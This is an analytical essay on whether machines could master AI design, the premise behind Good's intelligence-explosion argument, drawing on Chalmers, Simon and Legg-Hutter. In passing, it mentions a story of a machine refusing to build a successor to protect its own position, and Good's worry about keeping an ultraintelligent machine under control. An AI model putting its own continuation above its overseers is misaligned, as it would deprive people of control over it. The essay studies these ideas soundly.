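# Can a machine master the design of intelligent systems? The premise behind the intelligence explosion

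## Good's argument and the premise inside it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of systems designs a more capable one. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its best-known form in a 1965 paper that grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Good thought people would need to build only one sufficiently intelligent machine, because that machine would then build its successors. His argument starts from the claim, made in half a sentence, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The underlying idea, here called the design premise, is that designing intelligent systems is an intellectual activity that a machine could master.

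### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
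2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. Humans design the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a better machine than humans could, and therefore a better one than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor, and the intelligence of humans falls far behind.

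Good stated the definition and the point about design, then concluded directly that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His remark that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones implies that humans design the first.

A machine that designs better than people may still be unable to improve on itself. It must be possible to build something better than the first ultraintelligent machine. "Better at design" must also mean producing better machines, since a designer could surpass people just by producing the same machines in half the time. And a series of better machines is not an explosion if the gains shrink or the steps take decades. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in 2010 when he recast the argument as numbered premises.

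Good noticed the difference between what a machine could do and what it would do. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

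### Senses of "singularity"

Writers often call this scenario the singularity, but the word has several other uses. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who wrote of ever accelerating technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This description doesn't require a machine to design anything. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who made the word popular, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge argued that the creation of superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

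*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. The distinction matters because a machine can think the same thoughts on faster hardware without understanding anything new about how to design a mind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes singularity hypotheses more generally. Each names a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he traces to Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps more in turn. The design premise matters to this version of the singularity, whereas Ulam's remark could be true even if no machine ever designed another.

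### What the definition settles

If design counts as an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at it than people. This inference doesn't depend on any facts about electronics or brains. Similarly, we learn nothing about running from being told that a runner who is faster than everyone at every distance is faster than everyone at 200 metres.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel state this premise openly. Their one prerequisite for an explosion is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can understand its own design. They argue that any AGI would meet it, because an AGI by definition has all the forms of intelligence that humans have, and some humans would by then understand how AGIs work. They treat the question of whether anyone can build such a system as a separate debate and leave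 it aside.

Defining an ultraintelligent machine does not show that one can exist, and how hard it would be to build depends on what "intellectual" covers. If the word covers everything designers do, including running experiments, sensing that a result looks wrong and getting a colleague to explain an unpublished trick, the inference is safe, but a machine has to do all of that to count as ultraintelligent. If the word covers only reasoning from what is already written down, the machine might be easier to build, but it could surpass everyone at every intellectual activity and still be unable to design its successor. The dispute is then over whether design is wholly intellectual and whether a machine that fits the definition can exist.

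Good's earlier versions of the argument show the point more clearly because they don't use the definition. Good (1959), in a research report for IBM, required only a machine that was "good enough", costing say $100 million, which people could use to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a longer route. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then, for a small percentage more, one at the level of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had.

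A machine with Newton's gifts that had studied its own blueprints might or might not improve on them, so saying that it would succeed is a prediction. Good's 1965 definition removes that doubt from the inference only by moving it to the question of whether a machine could ever meet the definition.

Good offered more opinions than arguments on that question. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary attainments, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no reason for the factor of two. In 1962 he had acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and he guessed that the whole development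 would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which is evidence that he underestimated the difficulty but does not affect his conditional argument.

Much of the criticism since then has also been about existence. Thorstad finds two common strategies among critics. Some doubt that general intelligence is a coherent notion or that it applies to machines, and others deny that machines will reach the human level any time soon. For the sake of argument, he grants what both groups dispute and attacks the predicted growth instead. None of these three objections requires asking what designing an intelligent system consists of.

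### Four claims in one premise

That last question is harder than it looks, because the design premise contains four claims, and each could fail while the others held.

1. Designing intelligent systems is an intellectual activity.
2. The activity is abstractable, meaning separable from the particular people, bodies and institutions that now do the work, so that another system could do it.
3. General ability carries over to it: a machine that is good at intellectual work in general would be good at this work too.
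4. The ability still works when the thing it designs is itself a designer.

Good asserted only that design is an intellectual activity, and even this is open to challenge. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artefacts. If designing AI is a matter of techne, then some of the ability resides in computers, instruments and accumulated software, and a highly intelligent machine without a laboratory would lack that part of it. A defender of Good can fairly answer that the machine could have a laboratory too, but this concedes that intellect alone is not enough.

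An activity can be entirely intellectual and still be hard to separate from the people who do it. A note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, signed "A. Ed." and not by Good, suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they draw clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". Its example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the same worry applies to any craft that people learn by living among its practitioners. Good leaned the other way. He thought that a large part of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, and that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. If that is also true of designers, much of what looks like insight inseparable from the person is procedure that nobody has written out yet.

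Under Good's definition, the machine is better at everything, so its general ability carries over to design. Whether this holds for any lesser machine is an empirical question. Loosemore and Goertzel observe that a system could be smart enough to serve as a general household factotum, and so qualify as an AGI, yet be of no use in an AGI research laboratory. Perhaps not all humans can do such research either. Loosemore and Goertzel therefore limit their claim about the explosion to a machine that competes with the best human intellects. This is a substantial restriction, because it treats design skill as something beyond ordinary general competence.

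Success at other design tasks is weak evidence that a machine can design a designer. A machine that improves chess programs or circuit layouts makes products that don't design anything themselves, whereas Good's series requires every machine to be able to design the next. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had asked in the early 1950s whether a machine could outdo its designer at all. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument that, under certain assumptions, it could not. If one machine designs another, and knows both the second machine's code and that it is mathematically truthful, then the second ranks below the first on the paper's measure of intelligence. The assumption about truthfulness is strong, since programmers often release software whose correctness they cannot vouch for, and the paper allows that machines collaborating on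 a design might avoid this limit. Still, the result shows that the claim that a machine can design a better designer does not follow from the other three.

### Dartmouth and Minsky

Self-improvement was on the agenda of artificial intelligence before the field's first meeting. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed it fifth among seven aspects of the problem. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out activities best described as self-improvement, and that some existing schemes for this deserved further study. They added, "It seems likely that this question can be studied abstractly as well."

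In that sentence, "abstractly" seems to mean in theory, apart from any particular scheme. The authors did not claim that a designer's skill can be separated from the designer, so the sentence does not contain the whole design premise. Their general conjecture is closer to it. They proposed to work on the assumption that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". If skill at designing intelligent systems is a feature of intelligence, the conjecture implies that this skill can be abstracted too. They offered the conjecture as a starting point for a summer's work and did not argue for it.

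Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, returned to the subject in September 1966, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. He thought the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, a rapid evolutionary process would begin. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the end of the passage. There Minsky admitted that it was hard to say how close that threshold was, but he expected that the world would not be the same once it was crossed.

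Minsky asked for much less than Good did. His program needs a model of itself and a test for improvement, but it need not surpass anyone at poetry or chess. The test is the harder part, as Good had found in 1959 when he asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its way of classifying things. He could cite a formula that measures how well a method separates data points that fall into clusters, but he had no such criterion for more general material. He wrote that people without one rely on the aesthetic pleasure they feel in simple and cogent hypotheses, and he concluded that a machine would need a similar built-in preference.

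### What Good thought the work required

Good thought that to build an ultraintelligent machine, its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He gave most of the 1965 paper to a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how groups of neurons hold memories and meanings. He expected the first machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. Its designers would find the right settings for it, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, through "speculation, theory, and experiment" rather than by reasoning alone.

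Good also expected designers to manage without understanding everything they built. He thought a network with well-chosen parameters could learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so nobody would have to solve all the problems of semantics first. He left open how far later designers would need a theory of the brain, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But his account of the first machine includes experiments and a difficulty he had described in 1959, that the designer of an automaton must express in conscious terms what people do unconsciously. Both make it somewhat harder to defend the idea that design is an intellectual activity like any other.

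Objections to the design premise rest on three kinds of knowledge that are supposedly hard to separate from the people who now do the work. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated, or cannot state, in words or rules. For example, a boy at Good's old school was exceptionally intelligent and one of its best breaststroke swimmers, yet could not explain how he swam. Empirical knowledge comes from trying things out, so even a designer who reasons perfectly may have to build a network and run it to learn whether it works. Social knowledge is spread across laboratories, firms and suppliers, and no single member holds all of it. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, goes further and argues that it takes an entire economy to improve machines, and that hardware production and energy would soon limit the effect of a millionfold increase in the number of software designers.

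## What singularity arguments need from the premise

Whether these kinds of knowledge could prevent an intelligence explosion depends on what the argument requires a machine designer to do, and how many times in a row the machine must do it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) filled in the steps that Good left out. His version shows where people can still do the designing and where a machine has to take over.

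### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI within centuries.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
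3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, meaning simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument involves a machine that designs anything. Emulation is still relevant to the design premise, because a close enough copy of an AI researcher's brain would presumably share her tacit knowledge.

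The extension premise relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. So although emulation would best preserve a designer's unstated skill, it does not lead directly to more intelligent systems. Chalmers thought that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were all likely to be extendible, and that emulations could help people find an extendible method.

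People can do the extending, so this premise doesn't need a machine designer either. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. His example is Chalmers's remark that "we" will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind any AI that machine learning produces. But Walsh overlooks that Chalmers was talking about human researchers, who already improve learning algorithms. Walsh's distinction matters more for the amplification premise, where the machine has to do the improving.

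### From each system to its successor

The amplification premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, AI₀. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers reasoned by induction, which establishes a whole series from a first case and a rule for getting from each case to the next. Here the first case is that AI₁ exists, and the rule is that each system in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Enough steps of that size add up to AI++.

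The step from one system to the next depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis is much stronger than the design premise. A machine that designed intelligent systems only as well as people do would satisfy the design premise but would never start the series. A machine that improved on its designers once and could improve no further would also satisfy the premise.

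Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for systems of a certain type, provided that each could produce a better one of the same type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. One commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, came close to doing so. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium, reports that Aleksander expected gains in intelligence to bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

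The reply also contains a parody, suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, that shows why the thesis is necessary. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody copies Good's reasoning, including the step that counts teaching teachers as teaching, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain might shrink the gains. A defender of Good can answer that pupils always have human brains, whereas a designer can change the hardware and the learning method. That answer may be right, but it relies on facts about AI design rather than on the observation that designing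 machines is an intellectual activity.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restated the argument without it. He used three quantities:

- G is any capacity that can vary between systems.
- G′ (G prime) is the capacity to create systems with G. A system's score on G′ is the highest level of G that it could give to something it creates.
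- H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific ability, and that rises with G.

G is self-amplifying, relative to people, if people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in the line of systems that follows. In symbols, the second condition is that G′(*a*)/G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*) whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*.

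Suppose that people score 100 on G and can build a system that scores 110, so that their G′ is 110. The new system has 1.1 times their G, so its G′ must be at least 1.1 times theirs, which is 121. It can therefore build a system that scores 121, which can build one that scores about 133, and so on. If they all use this capacity, G grows without limit. The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as any level of H would come with some high enough level of G, even if a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G.

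Chalmers suggested programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. He thought it "not unreasonable" that people could create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems could create better programmers in turn. An AI system consists largely of software, so programming ability can be used to produce more programming ability. Most capacities lack this property. Someone who becomes happier or better at making peace does not become better at building systems with those traits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a similar distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "seed AI" improves both its performance at tasks and its capacity to improve itself.

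Choosing programming ability as G avoids one difficulty, because it no longer matters whether intelligent systems in general make good designers. But programming ability must then include everything needed to make a better programmer. If that also takes long experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, a system could write flawless code, and so have a higher G than its predecessor, without being able to build a better programmer than its predecessor could. Its G′ would not have risen. Chalmers's version of the argument is therefore vulnerable if making better programmers depends on tacit, empirical or social knowledge.

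### Steady and shrinking gains

Small differences in how G′ responds to G have large effects over many generations. If every generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, the level after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, which passes a hundredfold at the 49th generation. Chalmers also considered gains that halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on. In that case, G never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level, which is the limit of the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ….

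Shrinking gains can still produce growth without an upper limit, though. This happens if, for example, the gain in each generation is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). But a hundredfold increase would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so in practice this growth is no more explosive than in the halving case.

| Generations | 10% each time | Gain halves each time | 10% divided by generation number |
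|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions fix a minimum step δ, so his argument excludes series whose steps shrink toward zero. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether any machine could keep taking steps of that size. Economic models now express this question as a threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs only if a measure of returns exceeds 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that Good's conclusion may not follow if returns diminish.

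How explosive a series looks also depends on the scale. If δ is a fixed number of points, say 10 on a scale where people score 100, a hundredfold rise takes 990 generations instead of 49. Chalmers conceded that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence, and suggested treating δ as a ratio. A lone designer cannot design even one system more intelligent than itself on the formal measure in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*.

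The timescale also depends on how long each generation takes. At one year each, 49 generations fit within Chalmers's "decades", but at ten years each they would take almost five centuries. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If no generation can take less than, say, a week, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. An intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense does not have to reach infinity, so this result limits only the most extreme version.

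### What could go wrong

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. One group, structural obstacles, would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might be smaller than the last. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit. He was more worried about shrinking gains, but argued that a 10 per cent rise in ability might lead to breakthroughs that made the next rise larger.

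A related worry is that step-by-step improvement could get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers answered that a designer can also see a promising region of possible designs some distance away and leap straight to it. The designer must then recognise that a region is promising before exploring it, which is close to research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The design premise leaves open whether machines can acquire that skill.

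Correlation obstacles arise if G explodes but nothing that people care about rises with it. Each system in a series might program better than the last without being any better at science or at ending wars. Chalmers thought it an open question how far G correlates with such capacities. But he suggested that, for a capacity H that people care about, G need only rise with the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, better design ability might help a system create happy systems even if it doesn't make the system itself happy.

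Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, leave a capacity in place but unused. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may ban the work, or machines may decide that creating successors is against their interests, as in the story Good mentioned. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, although a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better systems might overcome them if it came first.

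In this classification, Chalmers does not separately discuss the possibility that a machine could be highly intelligent and still a poor designer, a gap that matters for the design premise. When he introduced the proportionality thesis, he said it might fail because "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers", and promised to return to the point under structural obstacles. But his discussion there covers only limits, failure to take off and diminishing returns. His correlation obstacles concern whether self-amplifying abilities bring other abilities with them, not whether intelligence brings design skill.

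The line between a missing capacity and an unused one is also unclear, as Chalmers admitted in a footnote about resource limits. Suppose a machine could design its successor if it had a laboratory and a thousand colleagues, but it has neither. If these count as favourable circumstances, the machine has the capacity and a defeater prevents the machine from using it. If they count as part of the ability, the machine's G′ is low and the induction fails. We learn little from a prediction that holds "absent defeaters" if lacking most of what makes AI research possible counts as a defeater.

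When commentators stressed embodiment and culture, Chalmers replied that builders could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a machine could never have a body or a culture. It also means that more has to improve from one generation to the next, because the designer is then a whole community of machines and its equipment.

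### The comparison with Turing

Chalmers supported proportionality partly by comparing people. He suggested that the difference in design capacity between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing produced a computer and the average human would produce nothing of importance. If small differences between designers have such large effects, a proportionate effect seems a modest expectation.

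To support the thesis, the comparison would have to measure the two designers and what they designed on the same scale. Suppose the scale is programming ability. The computers of Turing's day ran programs but did not write them, so both men's capacity to create programmers was about zero, and the ratio between those capacities is meaningless. If the scale is general intelligence instead, it's hard to say that a computer was more intelligent than nothing by any particular amount, though it was far more useful. We also have no independent reason to call the difference between the designers small, and it was enormous if we judge them by what they could design.

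The example fits a threshold better than a proportion. If designing a computer takes ten abilities, someone with nine cannot do it. Gaining the tenth makes a dramatic difference, but only once, and it doesn't show what another small gain would bring. The tenth ability may also come more from training or an unusual interest than from intelligence. Thorstad makes some of the same points and adds that one early success cannot show that gains will continue. The comparison does support the possibility that a machine slightly better than the best human could make a design that no human would reach, but the induction requires this to happen repeatedly.

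### Claims that need less of the premise

Several other singularity claims require less of the premise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change requires the least, because he extrapolated from long-run trends in technology that people invented. Ord reports that Kurzweil thought the data already showed double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but doubted that anything could become infinite in a finite world. The economist Robin Hanson argued similarly in the symposium. According to Awret, he accepted Chalmers's premises but relied more on historical and economic trends than on Good's recursion.

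Such arguments are weak because the trends they rely on may be too slow. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years and could at best produce AI+. He allowed that economic and cultural growth might do more, but saw little reason to expect a leap like the one from mouse to human within centuries. The trend argument also assumes that past growth will continue. If it continues only because machines take over research from people, the argument depends on the design premise again.

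The speed explosion requires machines to do design work only as well as people already do. Ord gives a version from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research behind the doubling. Once they run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years in total their speed becomes infinite. No system has to have better ideas than its predecessor, so the argument does not need proportionality. It assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought, but Ord notes that chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital. It also assumes that everything else speeds up with the thinking. In this series the 49th doubling would take about a fifth of a microsecond, which is too short to build and test a chip.

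Greater numbers of AIs can have a similar effect. Ord observes that in some recent models, AI does research as well as a human and becomes more efficient to run, so the same computers can support more and more artificial researchers. He calls this a labour explosion. Chalmers replied similarly to McDermott that speed and numbers alone could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, a speed-up of about 158 million times even before counting the number of people. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium and test a bomb, and faster thought would not have accelerated all of that equally.

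*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, lowers the requirement in another way. It defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research, and separates a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. Contributing to research is much easier than taking over all of it, but how much progress it brings depends on what people still have to do.

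Brain enhancement does not require design skill to be separated from the people who have it. Chalmers listed drugs, surgery, genetic changes, education and implants as possible methods. Enhanced researchers could look for further enhancements while keeping their tacit knowledge, their hands and their colleagues. This route is therefore the least vulnerable to the claim that design skill cannot be abstracted, although each enhancement must still help people find the next one. Chalmers expected the biological core to limit both speed and intelligence, so he thought enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

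Chalmers noted that a series of increasingly intelligent systems could in principle start from one with far less overall intelligence than a person, if it could improve itself or design a better system. At the start, such a system would need the ability to design designers, but not general ability. His theoretical example was the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles. He thought humanity was still the clearest case of a system able to start such a series, and that it was not obvious that anything less intelligent could do so.

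## Is there a general problem-solving ability that covers design?

Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" by choosing a capacity, such as programming ability, that already includes making better programmers. Good relied on a broader ability that applies to every intellectual task, including machine design. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI, made the best case that such an ability exists. He thought people do fundamentally the same thing whether they design a bridge, a medical treatment or a sales plan.

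### Design as search

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described a designer as anyone who plans how to turn an existing situation into a preferred one. On this account, a designer needs a description of how things are, a description of how they should be, and a set of possible actions. Designing is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the first description to the second. There are usually far too many sequences to try them all, so designers use rules of thumb to decide where to look and stop when they find a design that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing".

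He had already helped to build a program that worked this way. In the late 1950s, Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program starts again on that. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who has to take a child to nursery school:

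1. The child is at home and should be at the school, so the difference is one of distance.
2. Driving reduces distance, but the car won't start.
3. A new battery would make the car start, and a repair shop has batteries.
4. The shop doesn't know that the parent needs one, so the difference is now one of information.
5. A telephone call reduces that difference, and nothing prevents the call.
6. The parent calls, the shop fits the battery, and the parent drives to school.

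The method is not specific to cars or schools. GPS also used it to prove theorems in logic and to solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. By 1969, a version of the program had handled eleven kinds of task. If designing an AI system also consists of reducing the differences between what one has and what one wants, the same method should apply.

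But GPS needed people to supply the list of actions and a table of which actions reduce which differences. The parent knows that batteries start cars, but an AI researcher whose model loses track of long arguments often doesn't know which change to the training data or the network would fix it. Finding out is a large part of the job. Simon could reply that filling in the table is also a search, with experiments as the actions. That's fair, but if every problem counts as a search, we learn very little about how hard a problem is by calling it one. GPS could use knowledge about many subjects once it had that knowledge, which is a much weaker kind of generality than Good needed.

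### Problems without a fixed statement

GPS also needed someone to state the goal. In a 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that many design problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive statement. Describing urban poverty as a lack of income suggests one remedy, and describing it as a lack of schooling suggests another, so a planner can't finish stating the problem before she starts to solve it. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule like finding the mate in a chess problem, so a planner stops when the time or the money runs out. And every attempt has real consequences, since nobody can build a motorway just to see how it works out.

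AI design is partly like this. A team trying to lower a language model's error at predicting text with a fixed amount of computing power has a clear target, and can measure which of two designs is better. A team trying to build a more intelligent model must first decide what would count as more intelligent, and that decision will favour some designs over others. No result would show that its work is finished. But AI designers can train a small version, look at it and throw it away, which planners can't do with a motorway, so failures in AI design usually do much less damage, at least before anyone releases the system.

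Simon addressed this kind of worry in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, also from 1973, using the example of an architect who begins with only a vague idea of the house. The architect works on one well-defined part at a time, and each decision brings up new requirements from memory or from the client. This seems a good description of how people cope with such problems. It is also a reason to doubt that wicked problems are a special obstacle for machines, since human researchers have improved AI systems for decades without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The objection does show that a machine designer would need to revise its goals sensibly as it worked, whereas means-ends analysis takes the goal as given.

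### A formula for general intelligence

If somebody could write down what intelligence is, a machine designer would at least have a fixed goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do this. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned it into a formula:

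Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a simulated world.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
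- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, the agent's universal intelligence.

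The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They also favour breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have worked scores higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Some critics reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on prediction and treatment choice, finds the appeal to Occam's razor unconvincing as a basis for defining intelligence.

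Even if the formula is right, an agent with a high score may not be able to build another high scorer. In Chalmers's terms, Υ is a candidate for the capacity G, but it doesn't determine G′, the capacity to create systems with G. Some environments in E reward an agent for writing a program that does well in other environments, but they probably take many bits to describe, so an agent could fail in all of them and lose almost none of its score.

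The definition also leaves out how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter answered that if such a machine succeeded in enough environments, they wouldn't care how it did so. This is reasonable for measuring performance, but a designer needs to know what makes a system succeed. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, cannot run on a computer, because nobody can compute K in general. Υ also doesn't count the computation an agent uses, which may be the main problem for somebody who has to build a machine on a budget.

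### No free lunch

Some critics think that no general problem-solving ability is possible, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which concerns all the functions from one finite set to another. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarizes it, all search methods perform equally well when we average their performance over all possible functions.

The smallest interesting case has two points, *a* and *b*, and a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each. There are four such functions. Suppose we want to find a point with the value 1 and can check one point at a time.

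| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Checks needed, starting at *a* | Checks needed, starting at *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting at *a* is better for f₃ and worse by the same amount for f₂, so neither method is better on average. Learning from the first value doesn't help either. If the value at *a* is 1, the function must be f₃ or f₄, and the value at *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who always guesses that the two values match will be right about f₁ and f₄ and wrong about f₂ and f₃, which is no more often than someone who always guesses that they differ.

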